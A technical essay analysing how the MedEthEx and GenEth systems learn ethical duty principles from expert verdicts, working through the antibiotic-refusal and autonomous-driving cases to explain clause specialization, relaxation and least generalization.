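pᵢ + qᵢ ≤ 0, or equivalently −qᵢ ≥ pᵢ.

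The reason is visible in the second form, where the reverse of q is at least as high as p on every duty, so any clause that covers p also covers the reverse of q. A single verdict conflicts with itself if it favours an action that is not better on any duty.

Both halves of this condition are familiar from work on monotone functions. *On Exact Learning of d-Monotone Functions* (2025) notes that if a monotone function fits a set of labelled points, no negative point lies above a positive one. *On the monotonization of the training set* (2007) states in general form that labels that respect the ordering on part of a set can be extended to a monotone rule on the whole set.

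Two verdicts can conflict even if each looks reasonable separately. For example, with two duties, the positive cases might be (2, −1) and (−3, 1). In the first, the expert prefers an action that is two steps better on the first duty and one step worse on the second. In the second, the expert rejects an action that is three steps better on the first duty and one step worse on the second. The two cases sum to (−1, 0), which has no positive entry.

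No principle can match both verdicts. A principle that matches the first covers (2, −1), so it must also cover (3, −1), the reverse of the second case. It doesn't cover (−2, 1), the reverse of the first case, so it can't cover (−3, 1) either. It therefore gives the wrong answer in the second case, rather than no answer or a tie.

When no monotone rule fits every case, a program could choose one that makes the fewest mistakes. *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (Tao, 2025) studies how to find such a rule, or one that comes close to the minimum. Here the minimum is two mistakes among the four positive and negative cases. The program can reach it by getting either verdict right and the other wrong, by giving no answer on both, or by treating both as ties. All of these options make the same number of mistakes, so the expert has to choose between them.

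Anderson and Anderson describe contradictions more narrowly, as opposite verdicts on two ethically identical cases. The two positive cases are then exact reverses, as in the example of the bully's pleasure. The driving example would contain such a contradiction if it had only its original three duties, because Case 1 would be (0, 0, 2) and Case 6 would be (0, 0, −2). With all five duties, the two cases add up to (0, 0, 0, 0, 2), so the verdicts are compatible only because the system also records harm to persons.

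The cases (2, −1) and (−3, 1) contradict each other even though they are not identical. On a scale from −4 to 4, three verdicts that are possible on their own contradict (2, −1): (−2, 1), (−3, 1) and (−4, 1). Only the first is its exact reverse, so a check for identical cases would miss the other two. A program that relied on that check would keep raising bounds without ever finding a clause that worked.

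Legal theorists use the wider notion. In the model of precedent that *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) discusses, a court must follow an earlier decision if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. The paper gives an example of two past cases with different facts. The plaintiff won the first but lost the second, even though the second had more factors in the plaintiff's favour and fewer in the defendant's. These decisions are inconsistent, and a court hearing a third case that combined the factors of both would have to decide for both sides.

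If the expert stands by both verdicts, GenEth prompts for a new feature or a wider range of degrees. In the two-duty example, adding a duty that favoured the preferred action in the second case by 1 would make the sum (−1, 0, 1). Rescoring that action's advantage on the second duty as 2 would instead make the sum (−1, 1).

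## Tightening a clause by raising its bounds

If the verdicts are compatible but the principle covers the reverse of one of them, the program has to specialize the principle. In inductive logic programming generally, this means adding a condition to a clause. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, find logic programs attractive partly because a learning system can add or delete a condition without worrying about the order of the others, and the effect on generality is clear. *Learning relations and logic programs* describes top-down systems that add conditions one at a time.

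When every condition in a clause is a lower bound, specializing the clause means raising its bounds. Raising a bound from the bottom of the scale adds a new duty to the clause, and raising one that is already higher makes an existing requirement stricter.

Raising a bound far enough would exclude almost any negative case, but it would also discard many cases to which no expert has objected. MedEthEx therefore searches for a least specific specialization, a change that excludes the negative case and otherwise narrows the clause as little as possible. A change to lower bounds is more specific than necessary if any raised bound could come down by one step without letting a negative case back in. Several different changes to the same clause can pass this test.

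The idea comes from Bratko's *Refining Complete Hypotheses in ILP* (1999), which presents a program called HYPER as an alternative to the usual "covering" method. A covering system builds its rule by repeatedly adding the best-scoring clause. Bratko objected, among other things, that this produces unnecessarily long rules. The Andersons' programs adopted the small steps but still add clauses one by one.

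### Two refusals of the same antibiotic

In *MedEthEx*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) trained the "favors" version of the system on a different series of cases from the four in the table above, although one patient appears in both. In Case 1 of this series, a patient refuses an antibiotic out of an irrational fear of medication, although his infection will probably kill him. The expert would try again to change his mind. In Case 2, the drug and the infection are the same, but the patient refuses because of long-standing religious beliefs. His decision is fully autonomous, and the expert would accept it.

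| | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, positive (try again) | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Case 1, negative (accept) | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| Case 2, positive (accept) | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Case 2, negative (try again) | 4 | 4 | −3 |

MedEthEx learns a single clause from Case 1, and its only condition is that non-maleficence must be at least 1. The clause covers the positive case but not the negative one. It is crude as medical ethics because it would have health care workers challenge every refusal that leads to any harm.

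Case 2 contradicts the clause. Trying again with the religious patient scores 4 on non-maleficence, so the clause recommends it. Accepting his refusal, which the expert prefers, scores −4, so the clause doesn't cover it. Correcting this wrong outcome takes both kinds of repair. MedEthEx first specializes the clause, then adds another to cover the positive case.

A "favors" condition either requires a minimum advantage on a duty or limits the loss on it. This gives five ways to narrow the clause. A sixth, limiting the loss on non-maleficence, would be redundant because the clause already requires an advantage on that duty.

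| Change to the clause | Still covers Case 1? | Excludes the negative of Case 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand a larger advantage on non-maleficence | Yes, up to 4 | No, unless it demands more than 4 |
| Demand an advantage on beneficence | Yes, up to 4 | No, unless it demands more than 4 |
| Demand an advantage on autonomy | No | Yes |
| Limit the loss on beneficence | No | Yes |
| Limit the loss on autonomy to 2 | Yes | Yes |

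Three of the five tightenings can still cover Case 1. Requiring an advantage on autonomy excludes it, because trying again always scores worse on autonomy than accepting does. Limiting the loss on beneficence also excludes it. Under "favors", such a limit also requires that the action be no better than the alternative on beneficence, and trying again is better by 4.

Of the three that remain, only the limit on autonomy excludes the negative of Case 2. The case to keep, (4, 4, −2), and the case to exclude, (4, 4, −3), have the same scores on non-maleficence and beneficence, so no threshold on either duty can separate them. The limit has to be exactly 2, since a limit of 3 would let the negative case back in and a limit of 1 would exclude Case 1.

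The new clause, written as lower bounds, is (1, −4, −2). It supports trying again if this prevents at least some harm, unless the refusal is fully autonomous. The principle in the later article contains the same clause, which MedEthEx learned in that article from the case of the patient who refused chemotherapy.

The change gives up very little. On the scale from −4 to 4, the old clause covered 324 combinations of differentials and the new one covers 252. The 72 lost combinations are those with an autonomy differential of −3 or −4. None is better than the excluded case on any duty, so any monotone rule that rejects that case must reject them too.

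### Why the search order matters

MedEthEx first tries conditions on duties that favour the preferred action, then tries limits on what that action sacrifices. Case 1 therefore produced a condition on non-maleficence, even though the patient's autonomy was also at stake. The limit on autonomy appeared only with Case 2, when conditions of the first type were not enough.

The search order prevents a bad mistake. In Case 1, trying again loses 2 on autonomy, while accepting gains 2. A "favors" condition that permits a loss of up to 2 on autonomy but no gain would cover trying again and exclude accepting. With the opposite search order, the system could have learned from Case 1 to prefer whichever action shows less respect for the patient's wishes. That clause would have been complete and consistent on its one training case.

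A lower bound on autonomy that is low enough to accept −2 also accepts 2, so it can't separate the two actions in Case 1, whatever the order.

### Which bounds are permissible

The antibiotic cases illustrate a general rule. Suppose a clause covers a negative case n, and the program wants to exclude n while keeping certain positive cases. It needs a duty on which n scores lower than every positive case it wants to keep. On that duty it can set any bound v such that

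nᵢ < vᵢ ≤ the lowest score on duty i among the cases to keep.

No other kind of repair to the clause can work. To exclude n, at least one bound must be above n's score on that duty. To keep the positive cases, each bound must be no higher than their lowest score on that duty. If no duty allows both, no single clause can keep all those cases and exclude n, however many bounds the program raises.

The antibiotic cases leave only one permissible value for the autonomy bound, because −2 is the only whole number above −3 and no higher than −2. Usually more than one value is permissible. In the first driving case, the positive case scores 2 on autonomy and the negative case scores −2, so the bound could be −1, 0, 1 or 2. GenEth set it at −1, the lowest of these.

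The lowest permissible bound is the least specific, but it can produce a strange rule. In Case 1 of the antibiotic series, the negative case scores −4 on non-maleficence and the positive case scores 4, so any lower bound from −3 to 4 is permissible. A program that always took the lowest would set the bound at −3, and the rule would then accept an action up to three steps more harmful than its alternative. This would apply in both directions, so the program would return a tie for any two actions no more than three steps apart on harm.

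MedEthEx avoided this because a "favors" condition that requires an advantage starts at 1. With that bound, the clause selects the less harmful action whenever the two differ on harm and gives no answer when they don't. The least specific specialization therefore depends on which conditions the language allows. One verdict about a potentially fatal infection supports a bound of 1 no better than a bound of −3, but a doctor might recognise the rule that a bound of 1 produces.

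The program can exclude a clause's negative cases one at a time, because raising one bound never readmits a case that another bound excludes. To quickly check whether a single clause can cover a given group of positive cases without covering any negative ones, the program can set each duty's bound to the lowest score for that duty in the group. This is the most specific clause that covers the whole group, so if it still covers a negative case, every other clause that covers the group does too.

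The first two driving cases fail this check. On GenEth's three duties at that stage (collision, lane and autonomy), the positive cases are (0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, −2). Taking the lowest score on each duty gives (0, 0, −2), which is the negative of Case 1, so GenEth had to add a clause, as Anderson and Anderson report.

### When either of two duties will do

In the antibiotic cases, only the duty of autonomy could separate the two patients, but driving Case 4, the bale of hay, allows a choice. The clause that required at least −1 on both lane and autonomy covered Cases 1 and 3, but also the negative of Case 4, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4). The rule gives the following options for keeping Cases 1 and 3.

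| Duty | Lowest score in Cases 1 and 3 | Negative of Case 4 | Permissible bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lane | 0 | 0 | None |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 | None |
| Speed limit | −2 | 0 | None |
| Harm to persons | 0 | −4 | −3, −2, −1 or 0 |

GenEth could exclude the negative case by requiring at least 0 on collision or at least −3 on harm. Either change is a least specific specialization, since lowering the new bound by one step would let the case back in. GenEth raised the bound on harm. It relearned the whole principle when Case 4 was added, but the corresponding clause differs from the old one only in this bound.

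The two options give the same verdicts on all four training cases but differ on some other cases. The table below, calculated from the published clauses, compares them while keeping the rest of the principle the same.

| Differentials for taking control | With harm at least −3 | With collision at least 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −2, 0, 0) | Tie | Take control |
| (0, 0, −2, 0, 4) | No recommendation | Leave the driver in control |
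| (0, 0, −2, 0, 2), which is Case 6 | Leave the driver in control | Leave the driver in control |

In the first row, the driver is about to scrape an empty parked car. Setting the collision bound to 0 breaks the tie, because the autonomy clause then no longer supports leaving the driver in control.

The first row favours the collision bound, but the second favours GenEth's. In the second row, taking control would spare someone serious harm and make no difference to collisions. A principle with the collision bound leaves the driver in control, which is surely wrong, while GenEth's principle gives no answer. Each bound protects against only one of the two dangers. A principle with both would give the better answer in each of the first two rows, but it would be more specific than the verdicts required and would still get Case 6 wrong.

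GenEth may have raised the bound on harm, rather than collision, to keep the clause as general as possible. Differentials on both run from −4 to 4 at this stage, so each has nine possible values. Requiring at least −3 on harm removes a ninth of the clause's coverage, while requiring at least 0 on collision removes four ninths. It is unclear whether GenEth compares coverage in this way. Anderson and Anderson write that it raises the bounds "systematically", and Liao and colleagues write that it raises "selected lower bounds", but neither account includes a rule for selecting them.

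Anderson and colleagues explain more about this choice for MedEthEx. They acknowledge that other ways of dividing up the space would also cover all the positive cases, and they describe their program as biased towards constraining the fewest duties. That bias would not decide between the options in driving Case 4, where each constrains one extra duty. It also made little difference in the four medical cases in their article, because applying the rule for permissible bounds to each clause and its training case shows which duties the clause has to constrain. For example, the clause for the patient who refuses a drug because of false rumours has to constrain all three duties, because for each duty there is a negative case that only that duty can exclude.

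In the driving example, the negative of Case 6 is (0, 0, 2, 0, −2), and in the clause about autonomy only a bound on harm can exclude it without losing Case 1. The lowest such bound, −1, also excludes the negative of Case 4, which makes a bound on collision unnecessary. GenEth starts again with each new case, so it has no reason to include a collision bound, and its final principle still gives a tie in the parked-car case. A program that had chosen the collision bound at Case 4 and then only raised its existing bounds would still have it after Case 6, and would take control in the parked-car case. The same six verdicts can therefore lead to different advice, depending on an early choice and on whether the program revisits it.

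GenEth's second choice in Case 4 had worse consequences than its first. No existing clause covered taking control to avoid the hay, so GenEth added one and raised its bounds until it excluded all four negative cases. The final clause set a minimum of 1 for collision, although a minimum of 1 for harm would have excluded the same cases and kept the same share of the scale. Taking control in this case was four steps better on harm and only one step better on collision, but GenEth learned to take control to prevent collisions.

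If the bound had been on harm instead, the principle would have supported taking control in Case 6, where a person is in front of the car. The autonomy clause would still have supported leaving the driver in control, so the result would have been a tie. A tie is poor advice when a pedestrian is in the road, but it is closer to the expert's verdict than the result of GenEth's own clauses, which clearly favored doing nothing.

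### Is GenEth's principle as general as possible?

Anderson and Anderson write that GenEth aims for a "most general specification". In their 2015 paper, they similarly favour a principle no more specific than its training cases require. Anyone can check the published principles for this by lowering each bound by one step, while keeping the others fixed, and seeing whether the clause then covers a negative case. If it doesn't, the bound was higher than necessary.

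No bound in MedEthEx's four-clause principle is higher than it needs to be. Eight of the bounds are above the bottom of the scale, and lowering any one of them by a single step makes the principle cover a negative case.

GenEth's final driving principle has nine such bounds, and eight pass. The exception is in the clause about autonomy, which requires at least −1 on keeping within the speed limit. The only negative case that this bound needs to exclude is that of Case 5, the driver who is greatly exceeding the limit without an excuse:

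(0, 0, 2, −4, 0)

A speed bound of −3 would have been enough, because the clause's other bounds already exclude the remaining five negative cases. Raising it to −1 excludes no more negative cases in the training data. It makes the clause a quarter smaller and stops it from covering a positive case, the hospital run, which scores −2 on speed. The principle still gets that case right because another clause covers any action at least one step better on harm.

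The 2015 paper gives the same bound, so a typing error is unlikely, though the later text may repeat the earlier one. GenEth may have learned the bound from a milder version of Case 5, though the Andersons don't discuss this possibility. If the differential on speed had been 2 instead of 4, the negative case would have scored −2 and the lowest permissible bound would have been exactly −1.

The extra two steps change the principle's advice. One example is a driver who is speeding about as much as the one on the way to hospital, but has no passenger to save. Leaving this driver in control scores (0, 0, 2, −2, 0). No clause covers that action under the published bound, and a clause about speeding supports taking control. If the bound were −3, the autonomy clause would cover leaving the driver in control, and the result would be a tie.

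Anderson and Anderson summarise the principle as preventing speeding unless it might be an attempt to save a life. This summary is accurate for this driver only because the bound is tighter than the six verdicts require.

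## Covering a missed case by relaxing bounds or adding a clause

To cover a case that the principle misses, the program has to generalize the principle. It can lower the bounds of an existing clause until the case meets them, or it can add a new clause and leave the existing ones unchanged. Because the clauses are joined by "or", adding one can't exclude any case that the others cover.

MedEthEx and GenEth both add clauses. Their published procedures raise bounds and add alternatives, but have no step that lowers a bound.

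### A new clause starts with no restrictions

When GenEth raises bounds to exclude negative cases, it may also exclude some positive ones. As Anderson and Anderson describe it, the program then adds a new clause with every bound at its minimum, instead of lowering the bounds of an existing clause. The new clause covers every case, including the negative ones, so GenEth raises its bounds until no negative case meets them and at least one missed positive case still does. It sets aside the positive cases that the new clause covers and repeats the process for any that remain.

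The second driving case, in which the driver drifts in and out of the lane, is a simple example of adding a clause. At that stage GenEth had three duties (collision, lane and autonomy) and had tightened its first clause to (−2, −1, −1). The positive case, (0, 2, −2), fell outside that clause because its autonomy value was below the bound of −1. GenEth added a new clause, (−2, −2, −2), which had to exclude two negative cases, (0, 0, −2) and (0, −2, 2). The first has the same collision and autonomy values as the positive case, so only a bound on lane can separate them, and the lowest that works is 1. That bound also excludes the second negative case, so the published clause is (−2, 1, −2).

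In any clause that covers a missed case, each bound lies between the bottom of the scale and the case's own score. Progol, an influential inductive logic programming system, searches a similar range. Cropper, Dumančić, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Inductive logic programming at 30* that Progol first builds the most specific clause that explains one example, then searches between that clause and the empty clause, starting from the empty clause, which is the most general. For duty differentials, the most specific clause is the case's own list of scores. GenEth also starts from the most general clause and stops once it has excluded the negative cases, so its clauses tend to stay far more general than the cases they were learned from.

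### MedEthEx from two clauses to four

After the two antibiotic cases, MedEthEx had one clause, (1, −4, −2), that supported trying again and another that supported accepting a refusal if the autonomy differential was at least 3. The next patients in the conference paper on MedEthEx refuse a drug for a passing virus (Case 3), chemotherapy (Case 4) and facial surgery (Case 5). The intermediate steps below are reconstructed from the published scores and the final bounds.

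In Case 3 the expert would accept the refusal of the virus drug, so the positive case is (0, −2, 2). Neither clause covers it, because accepting prevents no harm and the autonomy differential is only 2. Neither covers the reverse, so the principle is silent and needs only a new clause. This clause has to exclude three negative cases:

- (−4, −4, 2), from the patient with an irrational fear of medication
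- (4, 4, −3), from the patient with religious objections
- (0, 2, −2), from the virus patient himself

Requiring an advantage on autonomy excludes the last two cases. The first case has the same autonomy differential as the case the clause must cover, so the program must also limit the loss on non-maleficence or on beneficence. Either limit is enough at this point.

In Case 4, which concerns chemotherapy, the expert would try again. The clause from the first antibiotic case already covers the positive case, (2, 2, −2), but the new clause also covers its reverse, (−2, −2, 2), which produces a tie. The reverse and the virus case have the same scores on beneficence and autonomy, so only a bound on non-maleficence can separate them. The lowest bound that does so is −1.

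The positive case for the facial surgery, Case 5, is (0, 4, −2), and no clause covers it. Its reverse, (0, −4, 2), is outside the third clause only if that clause limits the loss on beneficence to 3. A program that chose this limit in Case 3 already has it, and one that chose the other limit must add it now, so both end up with the same third clause. The program then needs a fourth clause to cover the positive case. This clause must require an advantage of at least 3 on beneficence to exclude the reverse of the virus case, and limit the loss on autonomy to 2 to exclude the reverse of the religious patient's case.

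The table shows the finished principle and what would go wrong if each bound were lower. The order of the duties is non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| Clause | Bound | Negative case that a lower bound would admit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −4, −2) | Non-maleficence ≥ 1 | (0, 2, −2), virus drug |
| | Autonomy ≥ −2 | (4, 4, −3), religious refusal |
| (−4, −4, 3) | Autonomy ≥ 3 | (−4, −4, 2), irrational fear |
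| (−1, −3, 1) | Non-maleficence ≥ −1 | (−2, −2, 2), chemotherapy |
| | Beneficence ≥ −3 | (0, −4, 2), facial surgery |
| | Autonomy ≥ 1 | None until the bound falls to −2, then (0, 2, −2), virus drug |
| (−4, 3, −2) | Beneficence ≥ 3 | (0, 2, −2), virus drug |
| | Autonomy ≥ −2 | (4, 4, −3), religious refusal |

The virus patient's case is the least dramatic of the five, but it matters as much as any. Its reverse keeps two bounds from being lowered, and would do the same for a third if the autonomy bound in the third clause were as low as possible. It also better supports the first clause's bound of 1 on non-maleficence. After Case 1, the bound was 1 only because of how "favors" conditions work, and −3 would have fitted just as well. After Case 3, even a bound of 0 is too low.

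### One bound, two published values

The autonomy bound in the third clause is 1 in the conference paper but −1 in the journal article by Anderson and colleagues, which lists the clause second. The other bounds are the same. Both values fit the cases, because the virus patient's case scores 2 on autonomy and the negative case that the bound has to exclude scores −2.

The most likely explanation is that the form of the conditions changed. Under "favors", a clause that requires an advantage must require at least 1, while a program that uses plain lower bounds can set a bound of −1.

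The difference has no effect within MedEthEx's dilemma, since accepting and trying again always differ on autonomy by 2 or 3. It would matter if the team extended the principle to choices where autonomy isn't at stake. Suppose one action is a step better on avoiding harm, the other is a step better on doing good, and they are equal on autonomy. The principle selects the less harmful action if the bound is 1. If the bound is −1, the third clause also supports the more beneficial action and the result is a tie, but no expert verdict supports either outcome.

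### When a lower number is not a looser bound

GenEth's published bounds sometimes fall from one case to the next, which looks like relaxation. In driving Case 4, the bale of hay, the wider scales for collision and for harm to persons took the lowest possible differential on those two duties from −2 to −4. Compare the clause about autonomy before and after:

| | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm to persons |
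|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the scale after Case 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Clause after Case 3 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Bottom of the scale after Case 4 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Clause after Case 4 | −4 | −1 | −1 | −4 | −3 |

The collision bound fell from −2 to −4 along with the bottom of the scale, so it still excludes nothing.

GenEth's bound on harm to persons also fell, from −2 to −3, but it became stricter because the scale had changed. On the old scale, −2 allowed any loss. On the new one, −3 rules out a loss of four steps, so the clause excludes the reverse of the hay-bale case.

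Anderson and Anderson print the speed bound as −4, although the scale for speed still ended at −2. The ethicist did not widen that scale until Case 5, so Anderson and Anderson may have copied the clause from a later run. The slip is harmless because neither −4 nor −2 excludes anything on a scale that ends at −2.

GenEth relearns its principle each time, starting from the bottom of the current scale, so it never carries an old minimum over to a wider scale. A program that kept its clauses would have to mark which bounds were real limits and which were only the lowest values on the old scale. Otherwise, a bound of −2 that had excluded nothing would begin to exclude losses of three and four steps, without any verdict to justify it. The same distinction would be needed when a scale narrows, since the number of features in GenEth and their ranges can shrink as well as grow.

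### Lowering bounds to meet a missed case

Real relaxation works from the cases upwards. Suppose a clause has bounds vᵢ and misses a positive case with differentials pᵢ. The smallest change that brings the case in sets every bound to

min(vᵢ, pᵢ).

The program lowers each bound that the case fails to meet to the case's score and leaves the other bounds unchanged. It keeps the resulting clause only if no negative case meets it.

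To start, the program needs a clause for the first case, and the most cautious one has the case's own differentials as its bounds. For driving Case 1 that is (0, 0, 2, 0, 0). Case 3, the hospital run, is (0, 0, 2, −2, 2), which fails the speed bound. Taking the smaller number on each duty gives

(0, 0, 2, −2, 0).

None of the six negative driving cases meets these bounds, so one clause can serve for both verdicts.

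Cases 1 and 2 can't be merged, because taking the smaller number in each position gives (0, 0, −2, 0, 0), which are the scores of the reverse of Case 1.

No other bounds that cover both cases could exclude more negative examples, because the merged clause is the most specific one that covers both. Idestam-Almquist states more generally in *Generalization of Clauses under Implication* that if any generalization of a set of examples is consistent with the negative examples, the least general one is too.

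The same test explains why two of the four clauses in MedEthEx's principle support trying again, even though the expert gave the same verdict for the chemotherapy and the facial surgery. The positive cases are (2, 2, −2) and (0, 4, −2). Merging them gives (0, 2, −2), which is the virus case with its signs reversed. A single clause broad enough for both patients would therefore also have the doctor press the virus patient, although doing so could do little good.

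The test also shows that MedEthEx had to add a new clause in Cases 2, 3 and 5, at least while its other clauses kept their bounds. In Case 3, relaxing the first clause to cover the virus patient's case would give (0, −4, −2), which would also cover the reverse of that case. Relaxing the second would give (−4, −4, 2), which would cover the reverse of the first antibiotic case. Relaxing a clause in Cases 2 and 5 fails in the same way.

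With GenEth's driving principle, the top-down method sometimes rules out relaxing an existing clause. The clause that GenEth added for the hay bale required only a collision differential of at least 1. Case 6, the person in front of the car, has a collision differential of 0, and lowering the bound to 0 would make the clause cover every negative case except one. A bottom-up clause for the hay bale would have kept all five scores, (1, 0, −2, 0, 4), and merging it with Case 6 gives (0, 0, −2, 0, 2), which no negative case meets. The two cases shared only that both verdicts prevented serious harm to someone, which GenEth's clause had left out.

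### Least generalization

Researchers in inductive logic programming call the merged clause a least generalization. The idea goes back to Plotkin's *A Note on Inductive Generalization* (1970), which credits his colleague R. J. Popplestone with suggesting that such generalizations existed. In Plotkin's first example, two bits of iron each melted when heated to 419°C, and the conclusion is that any bit of iron melts when heated to 419°C. The conclusion generalizes over the bit of iron, which differs between the two observations, and keeps the temperature, which is the same in both.

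His algorithm compares two expressions place by place. Wherever they differ, it replaces both terms with a variable, using the same variable wherever the same pair of terms recurs. The result is the least general expression that covers both. Taking the smaller of two bounds does the same for duty differentials, because it relaxes the bound only as far as needed to cover both cases.

The numerical version is much easier to handle. Plotkin warns that merging two clauses of nine conditions each can produce at least 81 conditions, which the program must try to prune. Merging two clauses over five duties takes five comparisons and always leaves five bounds. There is also always exactly one least general clause. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf, in *Least Generalizations and Greatest Specializations of Sets of Clauses*, survey richer logical languages and show that in some of them two clauses can have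 several minimal generalizations, none more general than the others, and so no least one.

Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf recommend least generalizations for generalizing cautiously. They point out that a program can divide its positive examples into groups and take the least generalization of each, instead of merging them all into a single clause. The driving cases require this. Golem, a bottom-up program from the early 1990s, builds its theories this way. According to *Schema Independent Relational Learning* (2015), it learns one clause at a time, starting each from a random selection of positive examples.

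### How far each method goes beyond the verdicts

A bottom-up program that takes the six driving cases in order, and merges whenever the test allows, ends with four clauses:

- (0, 0, 2, −2, 0), from Cases 1 and 3
- (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), from Case 2
- (0, 0, −2, 0, 2), from Cases 4 and 6
- (0, 0, −2, 4, 0), from Case 5

This principle is complete and consistent, like GenEth's, but it covers far fewer of the cases that no expert has judged. It also never produces a tie by supporting both actions. Two clauses can support opposite actions in the same case only if their bounds add up to a list with no positive entry. No two clauses in this principle meet that condition, and neither does any clause added to itself. In the parked-car example, where GenEth's principle supports both actions, the bottom-up principle supports neither.

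The difference is more serious in Case 6. Before the expert judged that case, the principle GenEth had learned from Cases 1 to 4 would have left the driver in control with a person in front of the car. A bottom-up principle learned from the same four cases gives no answer. Giving no answer is more honest than giving a wrong one, but it isn't necessarily safer. If a car does nothing when it has no recommendation, the driver stays in control and the person is in the same danger. Having no answer is an advantage only if the system responds by doing something else, such as consulting a human, and an adviser like MedEthEx has more time for that than a car does.

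In the medical dilemma, MedEthEx's published principle covers 440 of the 729 combinations of differentials, while a bottom-up principle for the four verdicts in the journal article covers 241 (calculated from the published scores). No two of the four cases can be merged, so the 241 are the combinations that equal or exceed a judged case on every duty. Any monotone rule that reproduces the verdicts must cover them. The other 199 are the speculative part of MedEthEx's principle, and they are a rough measure of how much the algorithm "greedily occupies space" around a training case, as Anderson and colleagues put it.

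Very little of that extra space lies within the dilemma. Its 18 cases combine three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two levels of autonomy, and the bottom-up principle gives a verdict in 16 of them. The exceptions are the two cases in which a compromised refusal would cause some or severe harm and the treatment offers no improvement in quality of life. Monotonicity doesn't settle them, because the nearest verdict comes from the chemotherapy case, where benefit was at stake as well as harm. MedEthEx's principle recommends trying again in both. Most doctors would surely agree when the harm is severe, so the bottom-up method's caution leaves them without guidance in that case.

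The Andersons prefer the more general principle. They object to decision trees, another method for learning rules from examples, partly because a tree learned from the driving cases covers fewer untested cases than GenEth's principle does. That is a good reason if the principle's extra answers are mostly right, but covering more cases doesn't ensure that they are.

Bottom-up learning also involves some guesswork, because each merge is a guess. The clause from Cases 1 and 3 covers (0, 0, 2, −2, 0), so it would leave the driver in control when he is speeding with nobody to save. Neither verdict supports this, because the merged clause combines the speeding allowed in Case 3 with the lack of anyone to save in Case 1. Under GenEth's published principle, the car would take control, which seems the better answer. A program that assumed nothing beyond monotonicity would have to keep a separate clause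 for Case 3, with that case's scores as the bounds.

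## Choosing which clause to repair

When a principle covers a negative case, every clause that covers the case is faulty and has to change. The program can find all of these clauses by comparing the case with each clause's bounds.

A missed positive case doesn't show which clause to repair, because no clause covers it and only one needs to. The program could relax the bounds of an existing clause, provided this doesn't admit a negative case, or it could add a new clause. MedEthEx and GenEth always add a clause, and some recent programs have a similar policy. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) describes a system in which language models write rules for classifying texts. If the system misclassifies a text to which no rule applies, a model writes a new rule.

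Finding the faulty clause is harder when clauses can use one another's conclusions, as in the Model Inference System that Ehud Shapiro built in the early 1980s. A false conclusion may then come from a sound clause that relied on an unsound one. Sammut's *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming* describes how Shapiro's program works back through the steps that led to the false conclusion, checking whether each intermediate statement is true, until it reaches a false clause. It removes that clause and, if the theory then fails to explain some true statement, adds narrower versions of clauses it has already rejected. Shapiro's *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* bases the procedure on Karl Popper's account of science as conjectures and refutations. This search is unnecessary for a duty principle, because each clause concludes directly that one action is preferable to another, so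 any clause that covers a negative case is false.

### Patching the clause at fault

When an expert verdict contradicts its principle, MedEthEx specializes the clause that covers the negative case, adds another if a positive case is still uncovered, and leaves the other clauses unchanged, as in the antibiotic cases. This fits the usual aim of theory revision, which Muggleton and De Raedt describe as changing the theory as little as possible.

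Anderson, Anderson and Armen don't explain what MedEthEx does when several clauses cover the same negative case. This doesn't happen in their published training cases or in GenEth's driving cases, where a calculation from the scores shows at most one faulty clause at each step. But an example is easy to construct from the principle that GenEth learned from driving Cases 1 to 4, which has one clause for actions that are better on staying in lane and another for actions that are better on preventing a collision.

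Suppose a driver has drifted out of the lane and is about to scrape an empty parked car, but steering back would hit a pedestrian. Taking control has scores of (1, 1, −2, 0, −4) on the duties concerning collision, lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm to persons, in the usual order. An expert would surely leave the driver in control. But the principle returns a tie, because the autonomy clause supports the driver while the lane and collision clauses support taking control.

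A bound of −3 on harm would correct either clause, but both clauses need it. If the program repaired only the first faulty clause it found, the tie would remain. Shapiro's system would continue, because it removes false clauses until the theory no longer implies anything false. MedEthEx could likewise repeat its check after each repair, but it would still need a rule for handling any positive case that satisfies both faulty clauses. Only one clause has to keep covering such a case, so the program has more freedom in tightening the other, and the result can depend on which clause it repairs first.

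Another option is to tighten the whole principle. Batzoglou (2026), in *Hypothesis Frontier*, describes a program that repairs logical formulas written by a language model. If a formula accepts objects that it should reject, the program can add a condition to the entire formula without working out which part caused the error. For a duty principle, this means raising the same bound in every clause. In the pedestrian example, every clause would require at least −3 on harm, so no action could be four steps worse on harm to persons, whatever else it achieved. That is a sensible rule, but the repair also makes sound clauses stricter, and it fails if any positive case needs the lower value.

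### Rebuilding the whole principle

GenEth relearns its whole principle from all the stored cases, so it never has to choose a clause to repair. Anderson and Anderson trace the first four driving cases step by step, and in each one the program starts again with every bound at its minimum.

| New case | Starting bounds | Principle learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−2, −2, −2) | autonomy ≥ −1 |
| 2 | (−2, −2, −2) | (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1 |
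| 3 | (−2, −2, −2, −2, −2) | Same as after Case 2 |
| 4 | (−4, −2, −2, −2, −4) | lane ≥ 1 or (lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3) or collision ≥ 1 |

After Case 1, only the bound on autonomy is above its minimum. When the ethicist enters Case 2, GenEth discards that bound and starts from (−2, −2, −2) again. The negative of Case 1 is still in the training set, and a clause that covers Case 1 can exclude that negative only by requiring at least −1 on autonomy. GenEth therefore restores the old bound and adds a bound on lane that excludes the negative of Case 2.

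GenEth restarts even when the principle has made no mistake. The principle learned from Cases 1 and 2 already gives the right verdict in Case 3, the hospital run, so a program that patched clauses would leave it unchanged. Case 3 introduces two duties, which brings the number of bounds to five. GenEth resets all five and learns the same two clauses again. For Case 4, the bale of hay, it starts the bounds for collision and harm at −4 because the ethicist has widened those scales.

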